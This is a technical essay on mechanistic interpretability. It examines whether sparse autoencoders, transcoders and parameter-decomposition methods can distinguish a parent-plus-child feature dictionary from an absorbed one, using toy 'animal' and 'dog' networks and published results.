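Whether "animal" is a natural latent depends on the observations. Suppose each of two sentences about the same subject reveals whether it is a dog, another animal or neither. "Animal" is then redundant but does not mediate, because even if we know the subject is an animal, we can still learn from one sentence whether the other is about a dog. The natural latent is the full three-way distinction. The correct and absorbed dictionaries both express it, and each can be converted exactly into the other, since an animal is either a dog or another animal, so the criterion does not favor either dictionary.

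Suppose that one sentence names the species and the other shows only that the subject is an animal, as in "it licked its paw". "Animal" satisfies both conditions. "Animal other than a dog", which is what the absorbed latent represents, fails redundancy because the second sentence doesn't show whether the animal is a dog. If all strengths are 1, even partial mixing fails. At δ = 0.5, the animal latent is 1 for other animals and 0.5 for dogs, so its value can't be determined from the second sentence. Only δ = 0 gives an animal latent with the same value for every animal.

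Natural latents can therefore single out the correct dictionary when some parts of the data share the parent feature but not the child. Activation vectors from one position do not provide such parts, so the researcher has to choose them, for example by comparing positions in the same text. If the chosen parts also share the child feature, the candidate dictionaries tie again.

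## Can the network's later layers tell the candidates apart?

Sparsity, trees, description length and angles are all criteria for judging a dictionary by the activation vectors it has to fit. We could instead judge it by how the network uses those vectors. Later layers measure the activation vector along certain directions, called readouts, and compute the model's output from these measurements. If one dictionary describes the measurements more simply than the other candidates do, we have a reason to prefer it.

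Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025), in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, argue for this approach. They distinguish "features of the activations", which help describe the statistics of one layer's vectors, from "features of the model", which the model's computations use. Features of the model would be the ones that give the simplest graph of the whole computation, with the fewest edges. They expect an SAE to find features of the activations because it is trained only on one layer's vectors.

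### Every exact dictionary gives later layers the same vector

We can't tell exact dictionaries apart by replacing the activation vector with each one's reconstruction and checking whether the model still behaves as before. They all reconstruct a dog as v + r, so the later layers compute the same thing whatever δ is. Trained SAEs do leave reconstruction errors. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that the reconstructions of an SAE for Llama 3 8B differed measurably from natural activation vectors. With such SAEs, the test compares how much their errors change the model's behavior, which is useful but doesn't show which SAE's atoms are right.

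The weights of the next layer don't settle the question by themselves either. Let W be the next weight matrix, with one row (a readout) for each neuron. If x = Dz, the neurons receive

Wx = (WD)z

The matrix WD is a table of connections, which lists how strongly each atom drives each neuron. For any invertible matrix G,

(WD)z = (WDG⁻¹)(Gz)

If we mix the code values with an invertible matrix G and change the atoms to match, every neuron in the later layers still receives the same input. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) proves this for the last step of a language model. Park and colleagues had to choose an inner product because of this freedom. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result for predictors trained on top of a representation. The best predictor makes the same predictions whether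 or not an invertible matrix has mixed the features.

We therefore can't use the results of the computation to choose a dictionary. But the table WD changes with the dictionary, so we can ask which dictionary gives it the fewest non-zero entries.

### Two networks with the same activations

Two networks can have exactly the activation vectors of the animal and dog example. Both have a "dog" neuron that reads r. Network A also has an "animal" neuron that reads v, while Network B has an "other animal" neuron that reads v − r. All neurons apply a ReLU. For a dog, v − r gives 1 − 1 = 0, so Network B's "other animal" neuron is off.

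| Neuron | Correct dictionary: v | Correct dictionary: r | Absorbed dictionary: v | Absorbed dictionary: (v + r)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, "animal" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |
| A, "dog" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| B, "other animal" | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| B, "dog" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |

In Network A, the correct dictionary needs two connections and the absorbed one needs three. In Network B it is the other way round. Choosing the dictionary that needs the fewest connections therefore gives v and r for Network A, but the absorbed atoms for Network B.

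In both cases the choice is unique up to the order and scale of the atoms. Each neuron can have just one connection only if every atom is perpendicular to all the readouts except its own. In Network B, the animal atom must be perpendicular to r, which gives v, and the dog atom must be perpendicular to v − r, which gives v + r. Any other δ can also be the right answer. For example, if the animal neuron read v − 0.3r, the connections would be sparsest at δ = 0.3.

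This is the best argument for using information other than the activations. The two networks have identical activation vectors, so any method that uses only those vectors must return the same dictionary for both, which will be wrong for one of them. We have called δ = 0 "correct" because v and r generated the data, but the absorbed dictionary better describes what Network B computes.

Observing the output doesn't tell the candidates apart. Suppose Network A adds the activations of its two neurons, while Network B adds the activation of its "other animal" neuron to twice that of its "dog" neuron. Both then output 0 for no animal, 1 for an animal that is not a dog, and 2 for a dog.

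### Unread directions and disagreeing layers

The criterion fails if the network never uses one of the directions. Suppose the later layers read only r. Then the animal atom v has no connections, and the dog atom r + δv has one connection whatever the value of δ. All the dictionaries tie, because the amount of v in the dog atom doesn't affect anything the network does.

In an example from Chughtai and Bushnaq, a layer of ten neurons approximates the function x², and the next layer uses only one weighted sum of the ten. That sum corresponds to one direction in activation space, and changes along the nine directions perpendicular to it don't affect the next layer. An SAE trained on the ten neurons would probably find several directions, but not the one the next layer uses.

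Two later layers can also favor different dictionaries. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream, which all later layers can read. If one later layer reads v and r, as Network A does, and another reads v − r and r, as Network B does, each dictionary needs five connections in total. Adding up the sizes of the connections instead of counting them would break the tie, with 5 for the correct dictionary and 4.12 for the absorbed one, but only if the atoms have length 1. If we leave the absorbed atom as v + r, the sums also tie, at 5.

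A researcher could choose the candidate dictionary that best fits the majority of neurons, or use a separate dictionary for each later layer. With separate dictionaries, the same activation vector would have several canonical descriptions, one for each later layer.

### Removing "animal" from a dog

Researchers usually test whether a model uses a feature by intervening on it. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale, and claims near the top require intervening and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. The simplest intervention is ablation, which sets a latent to zero.

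With the correct dictionary, ablating the dog latent on a dog input leaves v, an ordinary animal. But ablating the animal latent leaves r alone, which represents a dog that is not an animal. No input produces that vector, so training did not determine how the network should respond to it. The absorbed dictionary avoids this problem because its animal latent is already off for dogs, and ablating its dog latent leaves the zero vector, which is common. Trusting only ablations that stay within the data would therefore bias us towards the absorbed dictionary, regardless of what the network computes.

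The result on r alone can also mislead. Let us add a third neuron to Network A, which reads r − v, subtracts 0.5, applies a ReLU, and adds twice its value to the output:

| Vector | Occurs in the data? | Output of A | Output of B | Output of A with the extra neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no animal) | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| v (other animal) | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| v + r (dog) | Yes | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| r (dog without "animal") | No | 1 | 2 | 2 |

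Ablation separates A from B here. Removing "animal" from a dog lowers A's output from 2 to 1 and leaves B's unchanged. But it also leaves the output unchanged in the version of A with the extra neuron. We would conclude that this network doesn't use "animal" for dogs, although it does on every natural input, where the extra neuron is inactive. The extra neuron also gives both dictionaries four connections, so counting connections no longer distinguishes them. The count should probably include only connections that matter on real inputs.

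Grant and colleagues call such a neuron a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but becomes active under an intervention. They also point out that an unnatural vector can be harmless, for example when it differs from natural ones only along directions that later layers ignore.

Replacing the latent's value with something less drastic than zero doesn't solve the problem. Using the animal latent's average value, 0.25, would leave 0.25v + r. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) recommends resampling, which takes the replacement value from another input, because every such value occurs naturally. But the combination of that value with the original input's other latent values may still not occur naturally. Three in four inputs contain no animal, so resampling the animal latent for a dog leaves r alone 75% of the time.

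Grant and colleagues prove more generally that swapping individual coordinates between inputs always gives a point in the data only if the data contain every combination of the coordinates' values. Nested features never meet this condition, because the child never occurs without the parent. Choosing two different atoms would not fix the example either. Its data are the three points 0, v and v + r, which do not lie on a line. Three points can contain every combination of two coordinates' values only if one coordinate is constant, which would put the points on a line.

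Another remedy they discuss is to move the altered vector back to the nearest weighted average of natural vectors. Using all the data, this moves r alone to (v + r)/2, the vector for a dog at half strength. This vector contains as much v as r, so the intervention no longer removes "animal".

### How often do interventions mislead?

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* showed that changing activations along a subspace can affect a model's behaviour as intended and still mislead researchers about how the model normally works. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured this problem by planting hidden pathways in four language models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. Each planted unit measures one direction and, much like the extra neuron in Network A, has a threshold just above the highest value on any test prompt, so the models' answers to those prompts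 stayed the same. Liu and Chen could then switch the pathways off to identify which of 1.4 million interventions had depended on them.

Distance from natural activations did not reliably identify the bad interventions. Among interventions that produced the intended pronoun ("he" or "she"), those that worked through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than the others. Searching for an effective direction made the problem worse. *Distributed alignment search* trains a direction so that swapping the activations along it changes the model's answer as intended. When easily visible pathways were present, 81–100% of its successes on the pronoun task got most of their effect from those pathways.

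These pathways were artificial, so Liu and Chen also examined the original models. In GPT-2 and the two Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on a grammar task when the search had to avoid the direction that normally carries the answer. These results are reassuring for ordinary interventions, but the check works poorly when each neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual. Removing the parent of a nested feature might well produce such a combination.

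Ablation also tends to give stronger evidence for a subspace than for a particular atom. In the word-family interventions in *HiPACE*, for example, parent and child directions had comparable effects.

### The argument over features of the model

Chughtai and Bushnaq give several other reasons to expect a mismatch. Activations inherit structure from the data, including structure the network never uses. If the inputs happen to lie on a complicated curve and the network treats their coordinates as unrelated, an SAE will still find the curve. An SAE might also divide a curve into 500 small segments when the model's computations use 100 directions, with finer detail in the parts of the curve that matter for those computations.

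*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that automated interpretability scores fail to separate SAEs for a trained model from SAEs for one with random weights. This suggests that latents can seem meaningful because text has structure, even when the network has learned nothing from it.

Their example closest to our question is a smaller version of the coloured shapes, with red and blue squares and circles. An SAE with four latents learns the four combinations, which are the wrong units if later layers read colour and shape separately. If a later layer has one neuron for each colour and each shape, reading the separate features takes four connections. Reading the combinations takes eight, because each colour and each shape appears in two of them.

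One objection in the replies to the LessWrong post was that "red square" and "red circle" together cover everything that is red, so adding up their effects gives the same answer as "red" would. On this view, any dictionary that people can understand is an acceptable translation of the model's own language. The arithmetic is right. In Network A, multiplying the absorbed dog latent's value of 1.41 by its connection of 0.71 to the "animal" neuron gives the 1 that the neuron should receive. An absorbed dictionary can therefore account for every number the network computes on natural inputs.

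The authors replied that this defence would also justify using the raw neurons, which represent the activations without any error. They thought the whole purpose of a decomposition was to work out the model's features from its later computations. The commenter answered that people can identify which concepts are present from a "red square" latent but not from raw neurons.

Both sides seem right, but for different purposes. Understandable latents are enough to find out what information a layer contains, but not to support a claim that the network has one particular dictionary.

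Another commenter thought that steering with a feature or removing it, then watching the output, would show whether the model uses it. The authors agreed that this gives some evidence, but asked how anyone would know the ideal behaviour after such a change, or tell a true feature from a direction very close to it.

The authors also conceded that they had no conclusive argument, which is why the title says "may be". They don't claim that SAEs always learn combinations. Suppose an input activates three features of one kind and three of another. An SAE with a latent for each feature would need six active latents, while one with a latent for each pair, taking one feature from each kind, would need nine, so a well-tuned SAE learns the separate features. They argue that the model might still compute with the pairs, since nothing forces it to use the sparsest description of its own activations.

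According to a further comment, researchers should still look at the activations, because the weights of a classifier that separates A from B don't show whether the classifier is safe unless we know what A and B are. Readouts can help choose the atoms, but a researcher still needs data to find out what the atoms mean.

### What would make the answer unique?

Choosing among the candidates requires some restriction on which descriptions are acceptable. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, warn that loose rules for mapping a network onto a computation may admit too many claims about what the network represents. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) shows with small Boolean circuits that existing criteria for mechanistic explanations have such identifiability problems.

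Sparse connections are the restriction with the best theory behind it. Lachapelle and colleagues consider many tasks that each use only a few of the same underlying features. They prove that if each task's readout has to be as sparse as the true one, the features are unique up to order and scale. Treating each neuron as a task, we can apply their main conditions to animals and dogs:

- **The feature values must not be confined to a smaller subspace.** Animals and dogs pass, because their codes (1, 0) and (1, 1) point in different directions. A heart and kidneys that always have the same strength fail.
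- **There must be as many independent readouts as features.** This fails if no neuron reads v.
- **A neuron that reads several features must not have weights that cancel exactly for some combination.** The readout v − r violates this if v and r are the true features, which is why the two disagreeing layers could tie.
- **For every feature, the readouts that ignore it must together use all the others.** This fails if every neuron that reads "dog" also reads "animal".

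The theorem does not require the features to be independent, so it can still apply when they are nested. In experiments with images of coloured 3D shapes, sparse readouts recovered the underlying factors even when they were strongly correlated, while a method that assumes independence did much worse.

However, nesting can return in the readouts through the last condition. Suppose one neuron reads v and many others read v plus various amounts of r. The neuron that reads v has a single connection only if the dog atom is r, but the animal atom could then be v plus any amount of r. Requiring the sparsest codes for the activations did the reverse, fixing the animal atom at v and leaving the dog atom free. Using both criteria would fix both atoms.

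Counting connections also ignores thresholds. Suppose there are two colours and two shapes, and a layer has one neuron for each combination. The "blue square" neuron adds "blue" and "square" and fires only if the total exceeds 1. The "blue circle" atom is connected to this neuron but can't make it fire, because it contributes only 1. The four combination atoms need twelve connections in total, while separate atoms for colours and shapes need eight. Choosing the dictionary with fewer connections would therefore favour separate colours and shapes, although no neuron responds to a colour or a shape alone.

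A nonlinearity can also restrict the choice if it acts on each coordinate separately. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) works out which changes of basis the next layer's weights can undo. Without a nonlinearity, the weights can undo any invertible change. With a ReLU in between, they can undo only reordering and positive rescaling, so the ReLU singles out the directions of individual neurons. In a small image classifier, Godfrey and colleagues changed the values entering a ReLU, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest. Accuracy fell much more after a random rotation than after reordering and rescaling.

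The residual stream, where researchers often train SAEs, has no such nonlinearity. *ARO* (2026) describes how rotating every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream leaves a transformer's function exactly unchanged. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) allows only reordering and sign flips, probably because it keeps the learned scale of each coordinate in place. It also proves that these changes don't affect the values of the hidden neurons inside each layer. The table of connections from atoms to neurons doesn't change under a rotation either, because the atoms and the readouts rotate together. The neurons can therefore serve as a fixed reference for features in the residual stream. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) proposes a basis that stays the same even under general invertible changes.

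Superposition makes it harder to tell the candidates apart. With more features than dimensions, there can't be as many independent readouts as features, so the theorem of Lachapelle and colleagues no longer applies. Single neurons may also be the wrong reference. Chughtai and Bushnaq describe a layer of 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 functions, each spread over ten neurons. The readouts that matter would then be particular combinations of neurons, which a researcher would have to find before counting connections.

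## What have methods that use gradients or weights found?

An SAE trained only on activation vectors cannot distinguish Network A from Network B, because they differ only in what their later neurons read. Several newer methods also use the model's output, the gradients between layers, or the weights. Most of them still minimize the number of active parts on each input, which usually causes absorption again in the animal and dog example.

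### Training on the model's output

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, replace the activation vector with the SAE's reconstruction and run the rest of the model on it. Their end-to-end SAE minimises

KL(output with the SAE, original output) + λ‖z‖₁

The KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of output probabilities are. This loss has no term that penalizes differences between the reconstruction and the activation vector. A second version adds the squared errors at all later layers, to keep the model computing its output in its usual way.

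They trained SAEs on GPT-2 small, starting with 46,080 latents. These three, from layer 6, harm the model's next-token predictions by similar amounts:

| SAE | Active latents per token | Latents in use | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with later-layer errors | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Ordinary SAEs use many latents to represent details that barely affect the model's output. End-to-end SAEs took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train.

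When Braun and colleagues changed the random seed, the pure end-to-end SAE learned quite different atoms, while the ordinary SAE and the end-to-end version also trained to reduce later-layer errors learned similar ones. The pure version also had much larger errors at later layers, so the model was reaching the same output in a different way.

Network A, whose output is the sum of its "animal" and "dog" neurons, shows how this can happen. An SAE could use a single atom along v + r and reconstruct a cat as half a dog. On a cat, both neurons would then fire at 0.5, and the output would correctly be 1. The average L1 is 0.212, lower than the absorbed dictionary's 0.271, so the end-to-end loss is lower with one merged latent. Requiring each neuron to have the right value rules out the merged latent. The shortest vectors that give the right values are v and v + r, so the absorbed dictionary then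 has the lowest L1 penalty.

*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) reports that a short final training stage using both KL divergence and squared error improves the model's predictions about as much as full end-to-end training, with much less compute. Results on SAEBench, which includes an absorption test, were mixed.

### Predicting what a layer does

A transcoder has the same structure as an SAE, but it predicts a layer's output from the layer's input. The layer is usually an MLP, the part of a transformer that contains the neurons. In a cross-layer transcoder, latents computed from one layer's input can also help reconstruct the MLP outputs of later layers (*CLT-Forge*, 2026).

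*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) recommends transcoders over SAEs trained on MLP outputs. In a matched comparison on an image-generating model, *DifFRACT* (2026) found that transcoders reconstructed the output as well as SAEs or slightly better at the same sparsity in all six settings.

The layer's output matters most here. Suppose the neurons in each of Networks A and B write in perpendicular directions. In Network B, a dog activates only the "dog" neuron, so a transcoder can correctly learn one latent for dogs and one for other animals. In Network A, a dog activates both neurons, so the output is nested like the input. The transcoder can then absorb "animal" into the dog latent, which lowers the L1 penalty.

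Trained transcoders may not always do this. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise", whose encoders align with single neurons. A latent that copies Network A's "animal" neuron would also fire for dogs.

### Sparse connections between dictionaries

*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a way to make the connections between latents sparse, as well as the codes. It trains one TopK SAE on an MLP's input and another on its output, and penalises the Jacobian, the table of how much a small change in each input latent changes each output latent. With k latents active on each side, at most k² entries are non-zero, so the penalty is practical to compute during training.

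This is close to choosing the dictionary with the fewest connections, except that here both dictionaries can change. In Network A, a dog needs two connections if both dictionaries are correct (animal to animal and dog to dog), but only one if both are absorbed. Averaged over all inputs, the correct pair needs 0.30 connections and the absorbed pair 0.25, so the penalty favours absorption. Counting connections to the network's own neurons favoured the correct dictionary because those neurons stayed fixed.

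*The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) uses gradients without training an SAE. It rotates and rescales each layer's activations to align with the singular vectors of the Jacobian between layers, which are the directions that affect the next layer most independently. It also drops directions that do not affect the output. The method isolated the relevant features in a network that does modular addition and in a small image classifier. On GPT-2 small and a model trained on children's stories, interactions between features stayed fairly dense, and the features were no easier to interpret than those from principal component analysis. A basis has no more directions than the layer has dimensions, so it cannot give each feature in superposition its own direction.

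### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition splits the weights themselves into pieces. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) wanted simple pieces that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed for each input. Their first method worked on toy models, but it needed a lot of tuning, and each piece took as much memory as the whole network.

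Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made this cheaper. Their method, SPD, works as follows:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces. Each piece reads one direction of its input and writes along one direction of its output.
2. Train small networks to predict an importance g for each piece on each input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary).
3. Multiply each piece by a random number between g and 1, run the network, and penalise any change in its output.
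4. Penalise the importances, so that the method marks as many pieces as possible as removable.
5. Penalise any difference between the sum of the pieces and the original weights.

The random numbers matter because an unimportant piece has to be harmless whether it is fully on, fully off, or partly on, in any combination with the others. The claim that the method avoids feature splitting rests on this requirement. If 100 specialised pieces replaced one general piece, many of them would be partly on at the wrong time and make the output wrong. A transcoder has no such restriction, and can keep adding narrower latents even when the layer only applies a simple linear map.

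Bushnaq and colleagues tested the claim on a toy network that compresses five features into two dimensions, passes them through an identity matrix, then recovers them. SPD could use up to 20 pieces for each matrix. It used five for the first matrix, one per feature, and two for the identity matrix, the smallest number that can add up to it. The learned directions for the five features had a cosine similarity of 1.000 with the true ones. A larger version with 40 features in ten dimensions gave the same result.

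Another toy network computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. SPD split the weights leading into the neurons into 100 pieces, one per function, but treated the weights leading out as a single block of 50 pieces that work together. The earlier method had found about 100 separate components in the outgoing weights, which Bushnaq and colleagues think was due to a badly chosen setting. The pieces inside the block can also point in any directions, as long as they add up to the same matrix. Similarly, when a heart and kidneys always appear together, their separate directions can't be determined.

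### Can weights be absorbed too?

In none of these toy networks does one feature imply another. We can work out what the losses favour when one does. The "animal" neuron in Network A reads v and the "dog" neuron reads r. Here are two ways to split this weight matrix into rank-one pieces:

| Decomposition | First piece | Second piece | Pieces needed for another animal | Pieces needed for a dog | Average over all inputs |
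|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | "Animal" neuron reads v | "Dog" neuron reads r | 1 | 2 | 0.30 |
| Absorbed | "Animal" neuron reads v − r | Both neurons read r | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

Both rows add up to the original weights, since (v − r) + r = v. In the absorbed version, the first piece gives 1 − 1 = 0 for a dog, so removing any fraction of it changes nothing, and the second piece switches on both neurons by itself. The absorbed version passes every ablation test exactly and needs fewer pieces. SPD's loss is therefore lower for this version, even though Network A has an "animal" neuron that switches on for every animal.

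If the animal and dog strengths vary independently, the first piece no longer cancels for dogs. Both decompositions then need two pieces and have the same loss. The loss is also the same for every δ, with v − δr in the first piece and the second piece making up the difference.

Inputs that contain r without v, such as hot dogs, can break the tie, because they need one piece in the correct decomposition and two in the absorbed one. A few hot dogs are enough to favour the correct decomposition when strengths vary, but if all strengths are 1, hot dogs would have to be more common than dogs.

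A method that avoids feature splitting can therefore still produce absorption. The absorbed decomposition has no extra pieces, so counting the pieces in use would not reveal it. But its second piece writes to both the "animal" neuron and the "dog" neuron, so a researcher who checks what it writes can still see that the network treats dogs as animals.

### Parameter decomposition in a language model

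*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger version, called VPD, to decompose all 24 non-embedding weight matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. One of the two terms that VPD adds to the loss uses gradient ascent to search for the combination of removals that harms the output most, because random combinations may miss it.

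The second term penalises pieces that are important on many inputs, and is meant to prevent merging. In one theoretical construction, a layer contains 64 small circuits but uses only one on each input. Groups of eight circuits can add up to a single rank-one piece. Without the second term, merging them doesn't increase the penalty, because each input needs one piece either way. With it, separate pieces have a lower penalty. In the example of animals and dogs, the second term also favours absorption, because the first piece is then needed on 20% of inputs instead of 25%.

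The decomposition used about 10,000 pieces in total and an average of 205 per token. To test for feature splitting, Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the number in the main run. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and sparsity and reconstruction hardly changed. By contrast, transcoders used almost all their latents whether they had 4,000 or 32,000.

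This is good evidence that VPD does not keep splitting as its capacity grows. A second check found that 57% of latents in the smaller transcoder had more than one match in the larger one, compared with only 2.7% of VPD's pieces between its smallest and largest runs. This is weaker evidence, because VPD's pieces differed so much between runs that few could have had several matches anyway.

The comparison between seeds shows how large these differences were. It takes each direction's best match in the other run and averages the cosine similarities:

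| Method | Average best match between seeds |
|---|---|
| VPD, directions read | 0.52 |
| VPD, directions written | 0.48 |
| Transcoder trained on each layer's output | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoder trained on layer outputs | 0.61 |
| Transcoder trained end to end | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder trained end to end | 0.35 |

VPD was slightly more consistent across seeds than transcoders trained on the model's final output, but much less consistent than those trained on each layer's output. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions, and that faithfulness to the network's computation matters more than agreement between seeds.

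The ablation condition also held only partly. When an adversary had 20 steps to choose which unimportant pieces to remove, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83. With 320 steps it was 40, so removing supposedly unimportant pieces could completely change the output. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that much greater robustness is possible, but they do not think perfect robustness is desirable, because an adversary can add up tiny interference from many unused circuits.

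### Tying weights to activation features

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) argues that the weights alone allow many decompositions and that activations should narrow the choice. Its method, ASPD, trains an SAE together with rank-one pieces of a weight matrix, one for each latent. A piece is active exactly when its latent is. The active pieces must reproduce the weight matrix's output, and the latents must reconstruct the activations.

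ASPD works on larger models because predicting the output of one matrix is much easier than training through the whole model. Cao and colleagues decomposed one matrix in each of three models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B. On Gemma-2-2B, they gave a language model judge examples that activate a piece, mixed with one unrelated example. The judge picked out the unrelated example 62% of the time for ASPD and 20% for VPD, which is the same as guessing. Pairs of ASPD pieces also overlapped much less in the tokens they fired on, at 0.03 compared with 0.44 for VPD.

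For nested features, however, tying pieces to latents reintroduces the SAE's original problem. If the animal latent is off for dogs, so is its weight piece, and the dog's piece can produce the matrix's whole output for a dog. ASPD also drops VPD's requirements that the pieces add up to the weights and survive independent removal, because these had mixed or negative effects in its tests. Its better interpretability scores therefore don't show that it finds the right parent and child features.

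### Changing the network instead

Another approach is to train a network whose parts are easier to understand. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) trained models with most weights forced to zero, then looked for circuits, small parts of a network that can perform a task on their own. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with similar pretraining loss. Removing a circuit and keeping the rest of the network severely harmed performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

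A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights could be explained one at a time. This was not true of dense models, including Pythia-70M.

Sparse weights reduce the freedom to mix directions, because a rotation would make many zero weights non-zero. But they don't guarantee that the network has a parent feature such as "animal". A sparse network could store "dog" and "other animal" in separate places, and the absorbed dictionary would then describe it correctly. Studying a sparse network also wouldn't settle which features an existing dense model uses. The researchers also train *bridges*, linear maps that convert between a sparse model's activations and those of an existing dense model, so that a mixture of layers from the two still predicts text well. This shows that the two models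 can work together, but not that they have the same features.

*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) inserts a trained SAE, keeps its dictionary fixed, and changes the model instead. It adds small corrections to the model's MLP and attention weights, trained to minimize the KL divergence from the model's output without the SAE. If the SAE is exact, there is nothing to correct at any δ. Otherwise, the model adapts to the SAE's dictionary, whether or not that dictionary shows absorption. The method can reduce the SAE's harm to the model's predictions, but it can't show that the SAE's atoms are the right ones.

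### Are circuits themselves unique?

Choosing a dictionary by its role in the network's computation works only if the computation has one best description. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* tested this on networks trained to compute Boolean functions, small enough to list every candidate explanation. Uniqueness failed in four ways:

- Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour.
- One circuit allowed several interpretations of what its parts compute.
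- Several algorithms matched the network's responses to interventions.
- One algorithm matched several different subspaces of the same network.

The last of these is closest to the problem with dictionaries, because a researcher who knew the algorithm would still not know which directions carry out its steps.

Circuits found in language models vary, as they do in tiny networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) changed five settings of the search for the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete a date range with a later year. Different combinations gave many different circuits. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing the examples used in the search with equivalent ones can also change the circuit substantially, and proposes stability guarantees.

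*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven analysis choices and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so the choice between them matters. Some of the variation between circuits comes from imperfect search methods, so the result does not prove that large networks lack a unique best circuit. Still, a single discovered circuit is weak grounds for preferring one dictionary over another.

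### Has any method chosen between the two dictionaries?

No one has yet shown that any of these methods chooses correctly between a parent-plus-child dictionary and an absorbed one. SAEs with a short end-to-end stage have come closest to being tested on this, through SAEBench, but their results are mixed and do not establish that using later computation helps. No one seems to have tried Jacobian SAEs, the local interaction basis, parameter decomposition or weight-sparse training on a network where the correct answer for nested features is known.

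Such a test would require fairly few resources. A researcher could build an artificial network with many parent-child pairs, wire half of them like Network A and half like Network B, and run each method on it. A successful method would return separate parent and child features for the first half and absorbed features for the second.

By the calculations above, SPD and VPD would fail on the first half if all strengths were equal. A penalty on the number of neurons each piece writes to might fix this. In Network A, the correct pieces write to two neurons in total and the absorbed pieces to three, while in Network B the absorbed pieces write to fewer. Bushnaq and colleagues say their current measures of a piece's simplicity are only stand-ins and that finding a principled one is an open problem.
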